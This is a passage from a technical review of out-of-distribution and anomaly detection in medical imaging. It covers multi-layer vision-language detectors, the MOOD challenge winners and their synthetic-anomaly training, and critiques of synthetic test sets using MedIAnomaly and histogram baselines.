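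*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur et al., 2026) tests a detector that uses multiple layers of a vision-language model. For each layer, the detector measures how similar the image is to several text descriptions of the ID classes. It keeps all these similarities instead of just the highest, adds a compressed version of the image features, and computes a Mahalanobis distance on the combined values. Adding layers improved the detection of near-OOD histology images until the gain levelled off, but fewer layers worked better for unfamiliar findings on chest X-rays. This fits the pattern in the histology table, where scanner and stain account for much of the difference between ID and near-OOD images.

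CLASP selects its layers using only ID images. With the UniMedCLIP model, it reached 0.875 on OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD histology domains, compared with 0.632 for the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, though the underlying networks also differ. With BioMedCLIP, a Mahalanobis distance on the image features alone did better than CLASP. Islam and colleagues also tested an earlier rule that prefers layers whose confidence scores on ID images are tightly concentrated, but found only a weak link between that concentration and near-OOD detection.

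### What the classifier learned to recognise

A network's features also depend on its training task. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect in fetal ultrasound by training networks on the same images with different labels.

The collection has about 9,000 images of four standard views: abdomen, brain, femur and thorax. Wong and colleagues trained one set of networks to identify the view, the task that matters in the clinic, and others to identify the scanner model, the image file type or the mother's weight category. They combined each task with eight uncertainty measures, including softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, a multi-head ensemble and two feature-density methods. They repeated each combination five times, which produced 160 networks.

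Two OOD sets had covariate shifts. Both contained the same four standard views, but one came from a second site with similar scanners and the other from African clinics with less advanced machines. The other two sets contained views outside the standard four, one from the original site and one from the second site.

For the covariate shifts, networks trained to recognise the scanner were the best detectors with almost every uncertainty measure. Recognising scanners requires attention to noise and texture, which change with the equipment. For unfamiliar views from the original site, networks trained to name views were clearly best. For unfamiliar views from the second site, the scanner networks were again best, but only slightly. Wong and colleagues think this is because some of those images came from different probes or acquisition settings, so the "anatomical" shift was partly a change of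 equipment. The near-OOD sets of OpenMIBOOD have the same ambiguity.

The researchers then tested whether a good OOD detector helps a clinic avoid mistakes. They let the view classifier withhold its answer on the most uncertain images and measured its accuracy on the rest, over a range of thresholds. The scanner networks' uncertainty was useful for detecting new equipment, but it was generally worse than the view classifier's own uncertainty for deciding which answers to withhold, since an image from an unfamiliar machine is often still easy to classify.

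One reviewer found this unsurprising, since a classifier's own uncertainty ought to predict its errors best. The result still matters for choosing a detector. It agrees with the histology results of Oh and colleagues and with *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, which both found feature-based detectors better at OOD detection but worse at finding the classifier's errors. Wong and colleagues recommend that a hospital compare detectors on OOD detection if it wants a warning that its images have changed, and on accuracy on the cases the system keeps if it wants to refer difficult cases to a doctor. In their reply to the reviewers, they added that MSP had behaved much like the entropy score in early experiments, so its absence from the paper probably does not affect the conclusions.

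### Vision-language models under three kinds of shift

Ju and colleagues ran a similar comparison for models that match images with text. Besides the chest X-rays already described, they tested FLAIR, a model for eye photographs, and QuiltNet, a model for tissue images. Each test had 300 ID images and three kinds of OOD image.

| ID images | New disease | "Covariate" shift | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
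| Eye: normal, diabetic retinopathy | Macular degeneration, glaucoma | Ultra-widefield photographs | Everyday photographs |
| Lung tissue: benign, adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Colon tissue | Everyday photographs |
| Chest X-ray: normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans | Everyday photographs |

Their covariate category is broad enough to include colon tissue and chest CT, which keep labels such as "adenocarcinoma" and "pneumonia", but Hong and colleagues would call a change of organ or imaging method a contextual shift. Only the widefield eye photographs are a covariate shift in the usual narrow sense.

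As on chest X-rays, the detectors use either plain class names or more detailed descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote and clinicians checked. The versions based on LoCoOp also adapt the model with 50 labelled ID images per class.

| Detector (AUROC) | Eye: disease / covariate / photographs | Tissue: disease / covariate / photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 0.539 / 0.424 / 0.764 | 0.559 / 0.398 / 0.519 |
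| Detailed descriptions | 0.667 / 0.877 / 0.824 | 0.630 / 0.375 / 0.593 |
| LoCoOp, class names | 0.726 / 0.523 / 0.921 | 0.556 / 0.572 / 0.631 |
| LoCoOp, detailed descriptions | 0.741 / 0.624 / 0.883 | 0.695 / 0.499 / 0.667 |
| Energy, class names | 0.398 / 0.438 / 0.714 | 0.499 / 0.435 / 0.840 |

The adapted model with detailed descriptions was best on new diseases for both eye and tissue images, as it was for chest X-rays. For the other two kinds of shift, the best method varied. On eye photographs, the unadapted model with detailed descriptions was best at detecting widefield images, and adaptation lowered its AUROC from 0.877 to 0.624. On tissue images, the energy score was best at detecting everyday photographs but did no better than chance on a new cancer.

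Most of the detectors performed close to or below chance on colon tissue. This makes sense for a score based on matching text, since "adenocarcinoma" describes a colon tumor as well as a lung one. On chest CT scans, class names alone already reached 0.759, and detailed descriptions raised the score to 0.825.

A reviewer objected that the improvements were not consistent across models and shifts. Ju and colleagues replied that medical models struggle with everyday photographs because they were trained mainly on medical images. Their comparison supports this, since Meta CLIP, a general model that could not classify the medical images, detected everyday photographs with an AUROC of 0.99. They also replied that adaptation consistently helps with covariate shifts, but the drop on widefield eye images contradicts this.

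Ju and colleagues want a detector to route each kind of image differently, for instance by passing a widefield photograph to a model built for that camera. But on the eye images, the scores of everyday photographs overlapped heavily with those of new diseases and widefield images. A single score may therefore show that something is wrong with an image, but not whether to send it to another model, send it to a doctor or delete it.

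## Which methods won the MOOD challenge?

Methods that train a network on synthetic anomalies won the MOOD challenge in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The 2020 winner, Foreign Patch Interpolation (FPI), detected abnormal brain scans with an average precision (AP) of 0.962 and abnormal abdominal scans with an AP of 0.874. It was much worse at locating the anomalies, with pixel-level APs of 0.449 and 0.394. The organisers would not recommend any of the 2020 entries for clinical practice, and in 2024 they still saw a lot of room for improvement.

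### A secret test set

Entrants trained their detectors on the 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans. Zimmerer and colleagues kept the test scans secret so that entrants could not tailor their detectors to the anomalies in them. If entrants knew that a test set contained only brain tumours, for example, they could train a network on labelled tumours, and it would beat detectors that can find many other kinds of anomaly.

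Each team submitted its program in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers ran it on the test scans, with a limit of ten minutes per scan. Teams saw results for only four simple examples per dataset, three with an inserted sphere of random brightness and one normal. They could submit up to ten times, but only the last submission counted. They had to use the same algorithm for the brain and the abdomen, though they could train and adjust it separately for each. Because the scans came from public collections, the organisers also cropped and resampled them and shifted their brightness in undisclosed ways, which made it harder for teams to use outside data.

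The sample-level test used 688 brain scans and 599 abdominal scans, and the pixel-level test used 542 brain scans and 358 abdominal scans. The organisers created most of the abnormal scans by altering normal ones. The sample-level test also included a few naturally occurring conditions, which at least two people had checked. The pixel-level test had only synthetic anomalies, so the organisers knew exactly which points were abnormal. They sorted the anomalies into seven categories.

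| Extent | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Images | A picture, such as one of a gorilla, rendered into the scan |
| Local | Pathologies | An added tumour or lesion |
| Local | Corruptions | Changed contrast or shuffled pixels in one area |
| Global | Destructions | Missing slices |
| Global | Alterations | Heavy blurring |
| Global | Medical conditions | A rare condition that is not confined to one area |
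| Global | Corruptions | Slight deformations |

Global anomalies have no single location, so they appeared only in the sample-level test.

### The 2020 results

Sixty-five participants registered in 2020, but only eight valid entries reached the final ranking in each task. Two of the eight teams, A1 and A2, chose to remain anonymous.

| Entry | Method | Sample-level AP: brain / abdomen | Rank | Pixel-level AP: brain / abdomen | Rank |
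|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI | Synthetic anomalies | 0.962 / 0.874 | 1 | 0.449 / 0.394 | 1 |
| Naval Marimont | Restoration | 0.873 / 0.874 | 2 | 0.273 / 0.217 | 3 |
| Canon Medical | Autoencoder and synthetic anomalies | 0.845 / 0.871 | 3 | 0.416 / 0.288 | 2 |
| NUDT | Reconstruction with in-painting | 0.792 / 0.876 | 4 | 0.201 / 0.239 | 5 |
| Tuluptceva | Autoencoder, compared by features | 0.840 / 0.861 | 5 | 0.211 / 0.221 | 3 |
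| A1 | Not disclosed | 0.831 / 0.780 | 6 | 0.160 / 0.072 | 7 |
| Saase | Linear projection | 0.800 / 0.770 | 7 | 0.204 / 0.014 | 6 |
| A2 | Not disclosed | 0.634 / 0.816 | 7 | 0.002 / 0.014 | 8 |

The organisers ranked the entries separately on each dataset, then chose the combined order with the smallest total distance from the two rankings. Adding each entry's two ranks gives the same order. NUDT, a team from China's National University of Defense Technology, had the best sample-level score on the abdomen dataset but came seventh on the brain dataset. Its total of 8 put it fourth, just ahead of Tuluptceva's team with 9.

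At sample level, the five best abdominal scores were within 0.015 of each other, so the ranking depended mostly on the brain scores, which ranged from 0.792 to 0.962 for the same five teams. At pixel level, FPI led clearly on the abdomen and narrowly on the brain.

### Scores compared with chance

Chance level for AP is the share of abnormal scans in the test set. The organisers do not disclose this share because teams could tune their scores to it. In their design document for a later edition, *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024*, they mention keeping the class imbalance at "1/2 to 2/3". That edition had the same number of test scans as the 2020 one, so the ratio may have been the same too.

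The document does not specify whether that range refers to the abnormal or the normal scans. If it refers to the abnormal scans, chance level is between 0.50 and 0.67, and A2's score of 0.634 on the brain may be close to guessing. If it refers to the normal scans, chance level is between 0.33 and 0.50, and A2 did better than guessing.

The chance level also affects how good the best scores look. An AP can be rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1:

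$$\text{AP}_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{\text{AP} - \pi}{1 - \pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of abnormal scans. FPI's 0.874 on the abdomen becomes 0.75 if half the scans were abnormal, but 0.62 if two thirds were.

AP can make a weak detector look good when most of the test scans are abnormal. In the paper on the winning entry, *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2020) built their own test set from the challenge's training scans, with three abnormal scans for every normal one, so the chance level for AP was 0.75. An ordinary autoencoder reached a sample-level AP of 0.762 on the brain, and its AUROC was 0.495.

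At pixel level, a detector that guessed at random would score about the share of pixels that are abnormal. In the test by Tan and colleagues, anomalies filled less than 1% of each scan. If the anomalies in the official test were about as small, FPI's pixel-level score of 0.449 is far above chance, even though it is less than half its sample-level score.

### How FPI makes and finds anomalies

FPI makes each training example from two normal scans. It takes the same slice from both and selects a square patch between 10% and 40% as wide as the slice. It then picks a blending factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two slices inside the patch:

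$$x'_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,x_{\text{fp},i} .$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the first scan, and $x_{\text{fp},i}$ is its brightness in the "foreign patch" from the second scan. If the two values are 0.40 and 0.80, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 gives 0.50. Pixels outside the patch stay the same.

Both scans show normal anatomy, but people's organs differ in shape and position, so the patch rarely fits its new surroundings. The edge of an organ may stop abruptly or appear twice. These mismatches serve as the anomalies, so Tan and colleagues did not align the scans more closely. The anomaly is faint when $\alpha$ is small and becomes more obvious as $\alpha$ increases.

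The network receives the altered slice and has to estimate $\alpha$ for every pixel. The correct answer is $\alpha$ inside the patch and 0 outside it. It is also 0 for any pixel that has the same value in both scans, such as the black background. *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (2021), a follow-up paper, describes these labels as a mixture of "self" (0) and "non-self" (1). For a pixel with label $\alpha_i$ and network output $f_i$, the training loss is

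$$L_i = -\alpha_i \log f_i - (1-\alpha_i)\log(1-f_i).$$

The loss is lowest when $f_i = \alpha_i$. If the network cannot infer $\alpha$, its best output is the average label of similar-looking pixels. For example, if 90% of such pixels were normal in training and the other 10% had an average $\alpha$ of 0.5, the best output is 0.05. At test time, this output is the pixel's anomaly score.

Tan and colleagues found that FPI detected the test anomalies well only when the network had to estimate $\alpha$, the amount of blending, whether $\alpha$ could take any value or only five. FPI was ineffective when it always replaced the patch completely, and when $\alpha$ varied but the network only had to predict whether a pixel had changed. The researchers conclude that the network needs both varied examples and a difficult task, since otherwise it overfits to the artificial patches.

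FPI's developers made their own test set by altering a random sphere in each abnormal scan. They added uniform brightness or noise, moved the tissue towards or away from the centre, or filled the sphere with a shifted or mirrored copy of the scan. On this test set, FPI reached a pixel-level AP of 0.732 for the brain and 0.623 for the abdomen. Its official challenge scores were much lower, at 0.449 and 0.394, so the organisers' secret anomalies were evidently harder to locate.

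### Why reconstruction fell behind

Most of the other 2020 teams that described their methods trained a model to reproduce normal scans. Naval Marimont's team encoded each scan as a grid of codes and used a second network to estimate how likely the codes were. Unlikely codes raised the scan's anomaly score. To locate an anomaly, the detector replaced those codes with more likely ones, rebuilt the scan and compared it with the original. NUDT trained a network to fill in hidden parts of the image. Tuluptceva's detector compared the features of the original and its reconstruction instead of their pixels.

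Saase's method, which used no neural network, aligned each brain with a standard template, projected it onto the space spanned by normal brains, and used the remainder as the score. This closely resembles the residual score, but with pixels instead of features. The method's pixel-level AP was 0.204 on the brain and 0.014 on the abdomen, perhaps because abdominal organs are much harder to align.

Canon's entry averaged the scores of an autoencoder and a network trained to outline synthetic anomalies. Canon and FPI, the two entries known to have trained on synthetic anomalies, took the first two places at pixel level on both datasets. Their advantage was less consistent at sample level, where Naval Marimont's team came second without using synthetic anomalies and NUDT slightly outscored FPI on the abdominal scans.

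Tan and colleagues attribute the pixel-level difference to reconstruction errors being poor at detecting anomalies of normal brightness, such as displaced tissue. On their own brain test, the autoencoder's pixel-level AP was 0.012. Its pixel-level AUROC was 0.870, but they note that this figure is inflated by the blank background, which is easy to reproduce and contains no anomalies.

FPI had a further advantage because it was trained on artificial defects, and most of the official test used artificial defects too. Zimmerer and colleagues acknowledge that a chance similarity between the training and test defects could explain part of FPI's lead, but add that entries trained this way also did well on natural anomalies.

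Tan and colleagues also tested FPI on real lesions, using DeepLesion, which contains CT scans from 4,427 patients. They trained it on slices without annotated lesions and measured how well it separated 4,831 slices with lesions from 116,026 without. FPI had an AUROC of 0.648, while four reconstruction-based detectors scored between 0.405 and 0.501. The reconstruction scores were low partly because lungs contain a lot of fine detail, which is hard to reproduce, and lung slices were probably over-represented among the normal test images. At locating lesions within abnormal slices, FPI scored 0.701, compared with 0.923 for a network trained on labelled lesions. The researchers consider FPI's result too weak for outlining lesions but possibly good enough for highlighting suspicious regions.

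One practical benefit of reconstruction is that it gives a doctor a supposedly healthy version of the scan to compare with the original, whereas a network trained on synthetic anomalies gives only a map of scores.

### Easy and hard anomalies

To compare anomaly categories fairly, the organisers built a separate sample-level test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans. The median entry detected global anomalies better than local ones on both datasets. Entries tended to do worse on anomalies that were harder for people to see. In simple tests with inserted shapes, larger shapes and stronger contrast made detection easier.

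At pixel level, the entries performed much better on the brain than on the abdomen. For simple spheres and cubes, the median AP was about 0.8 on the brain and 0.4 on the abdomen. On the abdomen, the median entry clearly beat a constant guess for only a few types of anomaly, mostly corruptions.

Zimmerer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The brain scans came from healthy young adults and a single scanner, while the abdominal scans came from older people at many sites, with more varied anatomy and existing medical conditions. Most teams also developed their detector on the brain scans first and extended it to the abdomen later.

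The organisers also measured FPR@95, the false positive rate when 95% of abnormal scans are detected. The best result was 0 for some destructions and corruptions. For most types, especially local anomalies and medical conditions, they report that a doctor who wanted to find 95% of the abnormal scans would still have to inspect more than half of the cases.

If the number of scans a doctor inspects includes the abnormal ones, halving it is a strict standard on a balanced test. With 100 normal and 100 abnormal scans, the doctor has to inspect 95 abnormal ones, so the detector can flag at most five normal ones before the total exceeds 100. The standard is easier to meet where anomalies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 scans are abnormal, a detector with an FPR@95 of 0.47 cuts the inspections to about 494.

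The organisers did not recommend any entry for clinical practice, for two main reasons. The results varied too much between anomalies and between entries to favour one algorithm. Also, the anomalies that the entries found reliably were mostly obvious failures of the scan or the image file, which a trained physician would notice quickly.

### The winners of 2021 and 2022

All the 2020 entries analysed scans as two-dimensional slices, which can miss information from neighbouring slices. The 2021 winner, described by Cho, Kang and Park (2022) in *Self-supervised 3D Out-of-Distribution Detection via Pseudoanomaly Generation*, used three-dimensional blocks instead and came first in both tasks. The team created anomalies by copying and pasting parts of scans, then trained a network on the contrast between the normal scan and its altered version.

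Naval Marimont, whose restoration method came second at sample level in 2020, adopted synthetic anomalies for the 2022 edition and won. In *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge*, Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2023) worried that a network could detect FPI's patches from their sharp borders alone and might then miss diseases, which often have softer edges. The follow-up paper on FPI had already addressed this with Poisson blending, which adjusts a patch to match its surroundings at the border while preserving its internal detail. Naval Marimont and Tarroni considered that approach slow and complicated, so they looked for a simpler one.

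Their detector cuts three-dimensional patches from normal scans and alters them with rotations, noise and changes in brightness. It then gives each patch a random shape, which may be a box, a sphere or an irregular form made by moving a virtual brush of varying radius at random through a block of space.

The detector softens the border by blurring the shape before blending, so $\alpha$ rises gradually from 0 at the edge to its full value inside. Suppose a patch is 0.4 brighter than its surroundings. With a hard edge and an $\alpha$ of 1, the brightness jumps by 0.4 from one point to the next. If $\alpha$ rises in four equal steps, each jump is 0.1.

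A 3D U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in medical scans, learns to estimate $\alpha$ at each point. The scan's score is the average of its 100 highest point scores, so even a small anomaly can raise it.

The official test gave too little feedback to compare versions, so Naval Marimont and Tarroni made a validation set of 50 normal and 210 altered abdominal scans. It contained the anomaly types used by Tan and colleagues, plus two types with smoothed edges. Their first model, trained on boxes with hard edges, had a pixel-level AP of 0.845 when the smoothed types were excluded and 0.740 on the full set. The drop supports the concern that a network trained this way relies on sharp borders.

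| Training anomalies | Hard edges | Hard and smoothed edges | Combined models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, patches 64 points wide | 0.740 | 0.681 | Not tested |
| Varied shapes, 64 points | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.881 |
| Varied shapes, 128 points | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.940 |

Varied shapes improved the AP in both comparisons. Smoothed edges lowered it when the patches were small and raised it by only 0.02 when they were large. The researchers observed that the model trained on smoothed edges did better on difficult anomalies but worse on those with hard edges, so combining it with a hard-edge model makes sense. But they did not test a combination of two hard-edge models, which might also have beaten a single model. The gain from larger patches is uncertain too, because the researchers increased the overlap between the blocks that the network analyses when they enlarged the patches.

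Naval Marimont and Tarroni's final entry combined ten models. At sample level it came first on both the brain and the abdomen. At pixel level it came first on the abdomen but fourth on the brain, which was still enough for first place overall. They suggest that the brain result was weaker because they had tuned the settings only on abdominal scans. They give no official scores, and the placings alone don't show how much the method improved on FPI.

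### Editions since 2023

In 2023 the organisers replaced pixel-level AP with a metric that counts whole anomalies. An organiser confirmed to a 2024 entrant on the challenge's forum that the old pixel-level code dated from 2020–2022 and that sample-level scoring still used AP.

The organisers changed the metric because AP gives large anomalies too much weight. Suppose a test set has one anomaly of 100,000 points and nine of 1,000 points each. A detector that finds only the large one finds 92% of the abnormal points but misses nine of the ten anomalies.

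The new metric first turns the scores into a yes-or-no map, using a threshold chosen on simple examples if the team has not set its own. It groups neighbouring "yes" points into objects and discards those that are far too small or too large. A predicted object counts as correct if its centre lies within the outline of a real anomaly and its size is between half and twice that of the anomaly. The final score is

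$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}},$$

where TP is the number of anomalies found, FP the number of false objects and FN the number of anomalies missed. In the example, the detector scores $2/(2+0+9) = 0.18$.

According to the design document, an expert radiologist considered the matching rule reasonable. The rule allows an inexact outline but can heavily penalize errors in size. If a detector marks the right place but covers only 40% of the anomaly, the metric counts both a false object and a missed anomaly.

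In the same document, the organisers reviewed 2020 to 2023 and wrote that some methods excelled on specific anomalies but often struggled with clinically relevant ones. They had since added more anomalies of medical interest and reported better performance on medical conditions, without giving figures. They still saw "significant room for improvement" before the methods would be clinically relevant. Because the test anomalies changed, scores from different years would not be directly comparable.

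Searches turn up no winners or scores for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. For 2024, the organisers planned to announce the top three teams at the MICCAI conference and to publish a dedicated report if progress was extraordinary, so the results may exist only in presentations or on the challenge's website. MICCAI's programme lists a 2025 edition in Daejeon, South Korea, on 23 September. It is unclear whether the organisers held one in 2026.

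The 2022 winner therefore remains the usual point of comparison. *Screener* (2025), which presents a method for finding disease on CT scans without labels, compares against it as the top-performing method from MOOD. The benchmark was closed to submissions at the time, so the new method could not be entered.

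## Are synthetic anomalies and corruptions a valid test?

Synthetic anomalies are a valid way to measure how large or bright a defect must be before a detector finds it, but a poor guide to which detector will find real lesions or flag images from a new scanner. FPI, the 2020 MOOD winner, came last at locating real brain tumours in a later comparison. In 2022, a detector that used only each scan's brightness histogram came second in MOOD's sample-level task.

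### The case for artificial defects

A pixel-level test needs a label for every point in the scan. Experts who outline a tumour have to judge where it ends, and they may disagree. A program that inserts a defect can record exactly which points it changed, and it can produce hundreds of examples of something doctors rarely see. The labels can still be wrong, as Zimmerer and colleagues acknowledge, because a "normal" scan may contain a polyp or an abnormal kidney that nobody noticed.

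Artificial defects also let researchers change one property at a time. The MOOD organisers placed a sphere at a fixed position and varied first its radius, up to 80 points in the brain and 160 in the abdomen, and then its brightness. Most entries detected large spheres more easily than small ones, and very bright spheres more easily than very dark ones, probably because the scans' background is also black. The effect of size would be harder to isolate with real tumours, because large and small tumours may also differ in brightness, position and type.

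Synthetic anomalies also allow the normal and abnormal scans to come from the same source. Real abnormal scans often come from another hospital, which is why OpenMIBOOD's brain benchmark cannot separate the effect of a stroke from that of a scanner. Even a single collection can contain a shortcut. *MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports one in Hyper-Kvasir, a collection of images from inside the bowel. The normal images all have a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most of the abnormal ones have a black thumbnail or none. A plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.995 on these images. When researchers insert a defect into a normal scan, the rest of the scan stays the same.

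Finally, organisers can invent defects that entrants have never seen, which is hard to do with a public collection of one disease.

### Do simple shapes predict the full ranking?

Zimmerer and colleagues also checked whether a much simpler test would have ranked the 2020 entries in the same way. They made 100 abnormal examples by inserting spheres or cubes of random brightness, and compared the resulting rankings with the official ones. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of entries:

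$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Eight entries form 28 pairs. The last column of the table gives the probability that two unrelated rankings of eight entries would agree at least this well.

| Task | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
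| Sample-level, brain | 0.357 | 19 | 14% |
| Sample-level, abdomen | 0.642 | 23 | 1.6% |
| Pixel-level, brain | 0.500 | 21 | 5.4% |
| Pixel-level, abdomen | 1.000 | 28 | 0.002% |

The same entry won on the simple shapes and on the official test in all four cases. The abdominal results are good evidence of a link, but with so few entries, the sample-level brain result could easily be chance. A single very weak entry can also inflate tau. If it comes last in both rankings, it adds seven agreeing pairs, whatever the order of the others.

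The official test consisted mostly of artificial defects, so the correlation shows that results on one set of artificial defects can predict results on another, but not that either set predicts results on real disease. The organisers recommend the simple shapes for checking a detector during development. Naval Marimont's team used only the three abnormal toy examples for this and still came second and third. But the organisers do not expect a detector tuned on such shapes to do well in general, and they treat its score on them as an upper limit.

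### Training on defects like those in the test

Zimmerer and colleagues concede that methods trained on synthetic anomalies may have led in 2020 partly because the training anomalies happened to resemble the test ones. They suggest that the entrants' own synthetic validation sets could also explain some of the gain. But they point out that these methods also had top results on natural anomalies, and that follow-up papers had applied them successfully to other medical datasets.

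This reply is only partly convincing because the challenge included few natural anomalies, and none in the pixel-level task, where methods trained on synthetic anomalies had their clearest lead.

In *MedIAnomaly*, a much larger test on real disease, Cai and colleagues compared 30 detectors on seven collections of medical images, using the same network for similar methods wherever they could. All the detectors trained on normal images. The first three in the table below learned to find synthetic anomalies. Poisson blending and NSA are successors to FPI that blend the patch more smoothly into its surroundings. The last row shows the result of using the image's brightness as the score, without any training.

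| Detector | Lung opacity (AUROC) | 14 kinds of chest finding (AUROC) | Glaucoma (AUROC) | Brain tumours (AUROC) | Brain tumours (pixel-level AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI | 0.463 | 0.466 | 0.506 | 0.488 | 0.068 |
| Poisson blending | 0.819 | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.543 | 0.113 |
| NSA | 0.824 | 0.620 | 0.660 | 0.535 | 0.149 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.332 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.686 | 0.716 | 0.859 | 0.755 |
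| Brightness alone | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.413 | 0.668 | 0.630 |

FPI did no better than chance on any of these four collections. Its best result elsewhere was an AUROC of 0.815 on a second set of brain tumour images. But the normal and abnormal images in that set came partly from different sources, and brightness alone gave an AUROC of 0.804, so FPI may not have detected the tumours themselves.

At pixel level, the ranking is the reverse of that in the 2020 challenge. A plain autoencoder located brain tumours better than every detector trained to outline synthetic anomalies. Cai and colleagues conclude that such detectors perform poorly when real anomalies do not look like the synthetic ones.

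Two features of the experiment may make FPI look worse than it is. Cai and colleagues replaced the original network with a ResNet18 to make the comparison fair, so some of the shortfall may come from their implementation. They also used FLAIR scans, a type of MRI in which most tumours appear bright, which suits detectors that compare brightness. Even so, the gap between 0.068 and 0.332 is large, and the use of FLAIR can't explain FPI's near-chance results on chest X-rays.

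The best detector in the table, the denoising autoencoder, also learned from artificial corruption. It was trained to restore normal scans after coarse noise had been added. At test time it tends to replace a tumour with healthy-looking tissue. Canon's 2020 MOOD entry included a detector of this kind. Cai and colleagues class the method as reconstruction but note that others class it with synthetic-anomaly training. Artificial corruption can therefore help a detector find real tumours, at least when the network learns to remove the corruption rather than recognise it.

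### How realistic the defects need to be

More realistic training defects usually gave better results in *MedIAnomaly*. On X-rays with lung opacity, Poisson blending and NSA, which blend defects in more smoothly, raised the AUROC from 0.463 to about 0.82. AnatPaste, which uses an outline of the lungs to place more plausible lung defects, reached an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.682 for CutPaste, which copies a patch from one part of an image to another.

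In Cai and colleagues' results for lymph node tissue, the smoothly blended defects did worse than CutPaste and FPI, although the paper says they did better on every dataset. Poisson blending scored 0.443 and NSA 0.456, compared with 0.517 for FPI and 0.568 for CutPaste. Smooth blending makes a defect look more like a hazy shadow on an X-ray, but cancer in a lymph node changes the shape and arrangement of cells.

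The scores of 0.682 and 0.884 come from a two-stage version of these methods. The network first learns to separate normal images from altered ones. The researchers then discard its output, fit a Gaussian to its features for normal images, and measure how far a new image lies from that distribution. When they used AnatPaste's output directly, the AUROC was 0.769. Training on synthetic anomalies can thus produce useful features even when the network's output transfers less well to real disease. But a ResNet18 trained only on everyday photographs scored 0.870 with the same Gaussian step, so most of that performance did not require synthetic anomalies.

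### Sharp edges and brightness

A detector may also pass a synthetic test by picking up traces of how the defects were made. Naval Marimont and Tarroni, the 2022 winners, suspected this of their early model, which did worse once their validation set included soft-edged defects. Those defects may have been harder to find, but their remedy of training on both sharp and soft edges is sensible in either case. They validated it only on synthetic anomalies and left a comparison in clinical settings to future work.

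Brightness is also an easy cue, and some critics argue that many anomaly detectors do little more than threshold it. Zimmerer and colleagues think this is untrue of some MOOD entries, particularly FPI. They add that the problem often lies in the datasets researchers use to develop their methods, which they see as another reason for a controlled test.

*MedIAnomaly* supports this last point. In its main comparison, brightness alone located brain tumours better than several diffusion models did, and only the denoising autoencoder beat it. Detectors can therefore find real lesions for the wrong reason just as easily as synthetic ones. Organisers can at least make some synthetic defects match the brightness of the surrounding tissue. Cai and colleagues recommend always comparing a detector with a brightness threshold when lesions differ strongly in brightness from healthy tissue.

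### A detector that only counts brightness levels

Frolova, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2022) took this idea to an extreme in *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, with a detector that uses no neural network. It resamples every scan to the same resolution, clips extreme values, and scales the intensities to between 0 and 1. It then divides that range into 150 equal bins and records the share of the scan's points in each. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance between this histogram and the average training histogram.

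The researchers entered this detector in the sample-level task of MOOD 2022 without tuning it to the challenge, and it came second. They also tested it on their own collection of shifts, using chest CTs with lung nodules as the ID scans in one set of tests and brain MRIs with a benign tumour of the hearing nerve in the other. They compared it with their own implementation of the winning approach, synthetic-anomaly training, and with an ensemble of segmentation networks, which outline the nodules or tumours.

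| OOD scans (AUROC) | Histogram | Winning approach, reimplemented | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT from other scanners | 0.994 | 0.599 | 0.547 |
| Head CT | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.842 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.994 | 0.453 | 0.584 |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 (larger set) | 0.996 | 0.372 | 0.889 |
| Chest CT, lung cancer | 0.992 | 0.410 | 0.915 |
| Chest CT, synthetic changes | 0.996 | 0.794 | 0.693 |
| Average of all seven CT tests | 0.996 | 0.557 | 0.755 |
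| Average of all four MRI tests | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.611 |

Frolova and colleagues conclude that MOOD rewards methods that exploit what entrants know about the test. The organisers kept the test scans secret but had described the categories of anomaly, most of which were synthetic. In the table, the winning approach does best on CT when the changes are synthetic, as expected if Frolova and colleagues are right.

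The average of 0.557 is weak evidence against the 2021 winner itself, though. Frolova and colleagues wrote their own version rather than using Naval Marimont and Tarroni's code. Their version combines the winner's approach with technical improvements and draws its defects in shapes taken from a random noise pattern. All the ID chest scans also contained nodules, so the network had to treat real lesions as normal. A later version by the same group scored 0.83 on head CT, up from 0.537, so the implementation clearly matters.

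### Why the histogram results look too good

A histogram of a whole scan should miss small lesions. A round lesion 2 cm across occupies about 4 cubic centimetres. A chest scan may cover 35 by 35 by 30 cm, or nearly 37,000 cubic centimetres, so the lesion accounts for about one voxel in 9,000. Ordinary differences in body fat or lung volume between two patients change the histogram far more. The histogram also discards position, so a kidney on the wrong side or tissue moved elsewhere in the body would leave it unchanged.

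This makes the AUROC of 0.996 on synthetic changes surprising. Frolova and colleagues applied one of six changes to each scan, chosen at random, and one of them shuffles the points within a small area. Shuffling changes where the points are, but not how many have each brightness. If a sixth of the altered scans had the same histograms as ordinary scans, the best possible AUROC would be about

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.5 = 0.92 .$$

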